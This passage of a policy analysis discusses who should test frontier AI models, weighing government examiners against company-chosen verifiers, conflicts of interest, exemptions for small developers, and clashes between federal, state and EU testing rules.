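Supporters of government testing reply that there are few companies to examine. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch. ARI proposes giving examiners dedicated funding and perhaps a national laboratory's special pay rules.

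ARI expects the volume of work to become a bigger problem than expertise. If five companies each released six models a year, and examiners tested each model in five risk areas, they would need to do 150 examinations a year. Examiners could run automated cyber tests at that rate, but not human uplift studies. The workload is ARI's main reason for allowing private verifiers later. A common suite would also reduce the work, because examiners could reuse tasks and software instead of starting again at each company.

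### Would the companies control their testers?

Companies know the most about frontier models, so anyone writing the tests will need their help. They may use that position to make the tests easier or to steer them away from their own weaknesses. They could also influence evaluators by paying them. Anthropic's draft bill would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This prevents companies from directly buying a good result, but an evaluator that wants another contract still has a reason not to upset its client, as the laboratories that tested European cars did.

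ARI proposes separating the payment of verifiers from the choice of verifiers. Companies would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, which would pay the verifiers. No verifier could get more than a set share of its revenue from one company. Verifiers and government examiners would rotate, and the rules would restrict job moves between the examiners and the companies they examine.

The government could also assign a second verifier. If the verifiers that companies chose consistently found less danger than the assigned ones, that would be good evidence of bias, like the evidence from the German banks. ARI proposes that officials investigate any marked difference between two examinations.

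If the taskforce sat within the scientific panel, Paskov and colleagues would exclude industry from membership but let industry experts give advice. This would shrink the pool of candidates, since many of the best evaluators work for AI companies or did recently. Paskov and colleagues suggest good salaries and flexible hiring to make up for this.

An honest official who learns about AI mainly from five companies may come to share their view of which risks are realistic, and none of these measures does much to prevent that. Publishing the threat scenarios would help, because outside specialists could object to them even if the questions stayed secret.

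### Would smaller firms suffer?

The Next Web objects that a large company already does everything listed in OpenAI's proposal, while a smaller rival would have to build a department to comply. Fixed costs do affect small companies more. A testing programme that cost $5 million a year would equal 5% of a $100 million training budget but 0.05% of a $10 billion one. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports similar complaints from industry about the auditing rules in the Great American AI Act.

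Most of the proposals address this by exempting smaller companies. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer would need a licensed verifier only if, over three years, it had both earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

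These exemptions protect competition but not necessarily safety, since a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. ARI acknowledges that computing power is also an imperfect guide, because more efficient methods let newer models match older ones with less computation. It wants the regulator to review the computing threshold regularly and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do. Defining them that way would require a cheap common test for every developer whose models might qualify.

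If the government wrote and ran the tests, it could also pay most of the cost. A small developer would have to provide access and answer questions, but not hire virologists. In this respect, a common suite may be easier on small firms than the EU's approach, which requires each provider to design and justify its own evaluations.

### What if different authorities want different tests?

In the US, the sharpest conflict is between Congress and the states. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws on AI. The July FRONTIER Act was narrower and would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. By December,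 none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

ARI suggests that obeying the federal rule should count as obeying a state rule on the same subject, but only if the federal rule is at least as protective. States could still demand more. Anthropic's June framework would leave state rules in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. Its leaked bill would override some of them.

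Different pass marks are a fairly small problem. If federal law allowed a model to solve up to 50% of a set of tasks and California allowed 40%, a company could satisfy both by meeting California's limit. Differences in what counts as harm are harder to handle. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws count a catastrophe only if the deaths or damage come from a "single incident", whereas the Great American AI Act had no such condition. A model that helped criminals carry out thousands of small thefts, worth more than $1 billion in total, might therefore count as a catastrophic risk under the Act but not under the state laws. Evaluators would need different scenarios, and probably different tasks, for each definition.

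Paskov and colleagues hope the EU's standards will spread to other countries. Companies might adopt them everywhere to keep access to the EU market, which earlier estimates put at 15% to 22% of the world total, and other governments might copy them. Paskov and colleagues also want the taskforce to work with AI safety institutes to bring their standards closer together.

Secrecy makes it harder for authorities to accept each other's tests. The Risk Evaluation Act would classify its tests, and the European Commission is buying tools that it will keep private. Neither authority could judge whether the other's test was good enough unless they shared the tasks in confidence. The safety institutes have already shared a test this way, but no company's right to release a model depended on the result.
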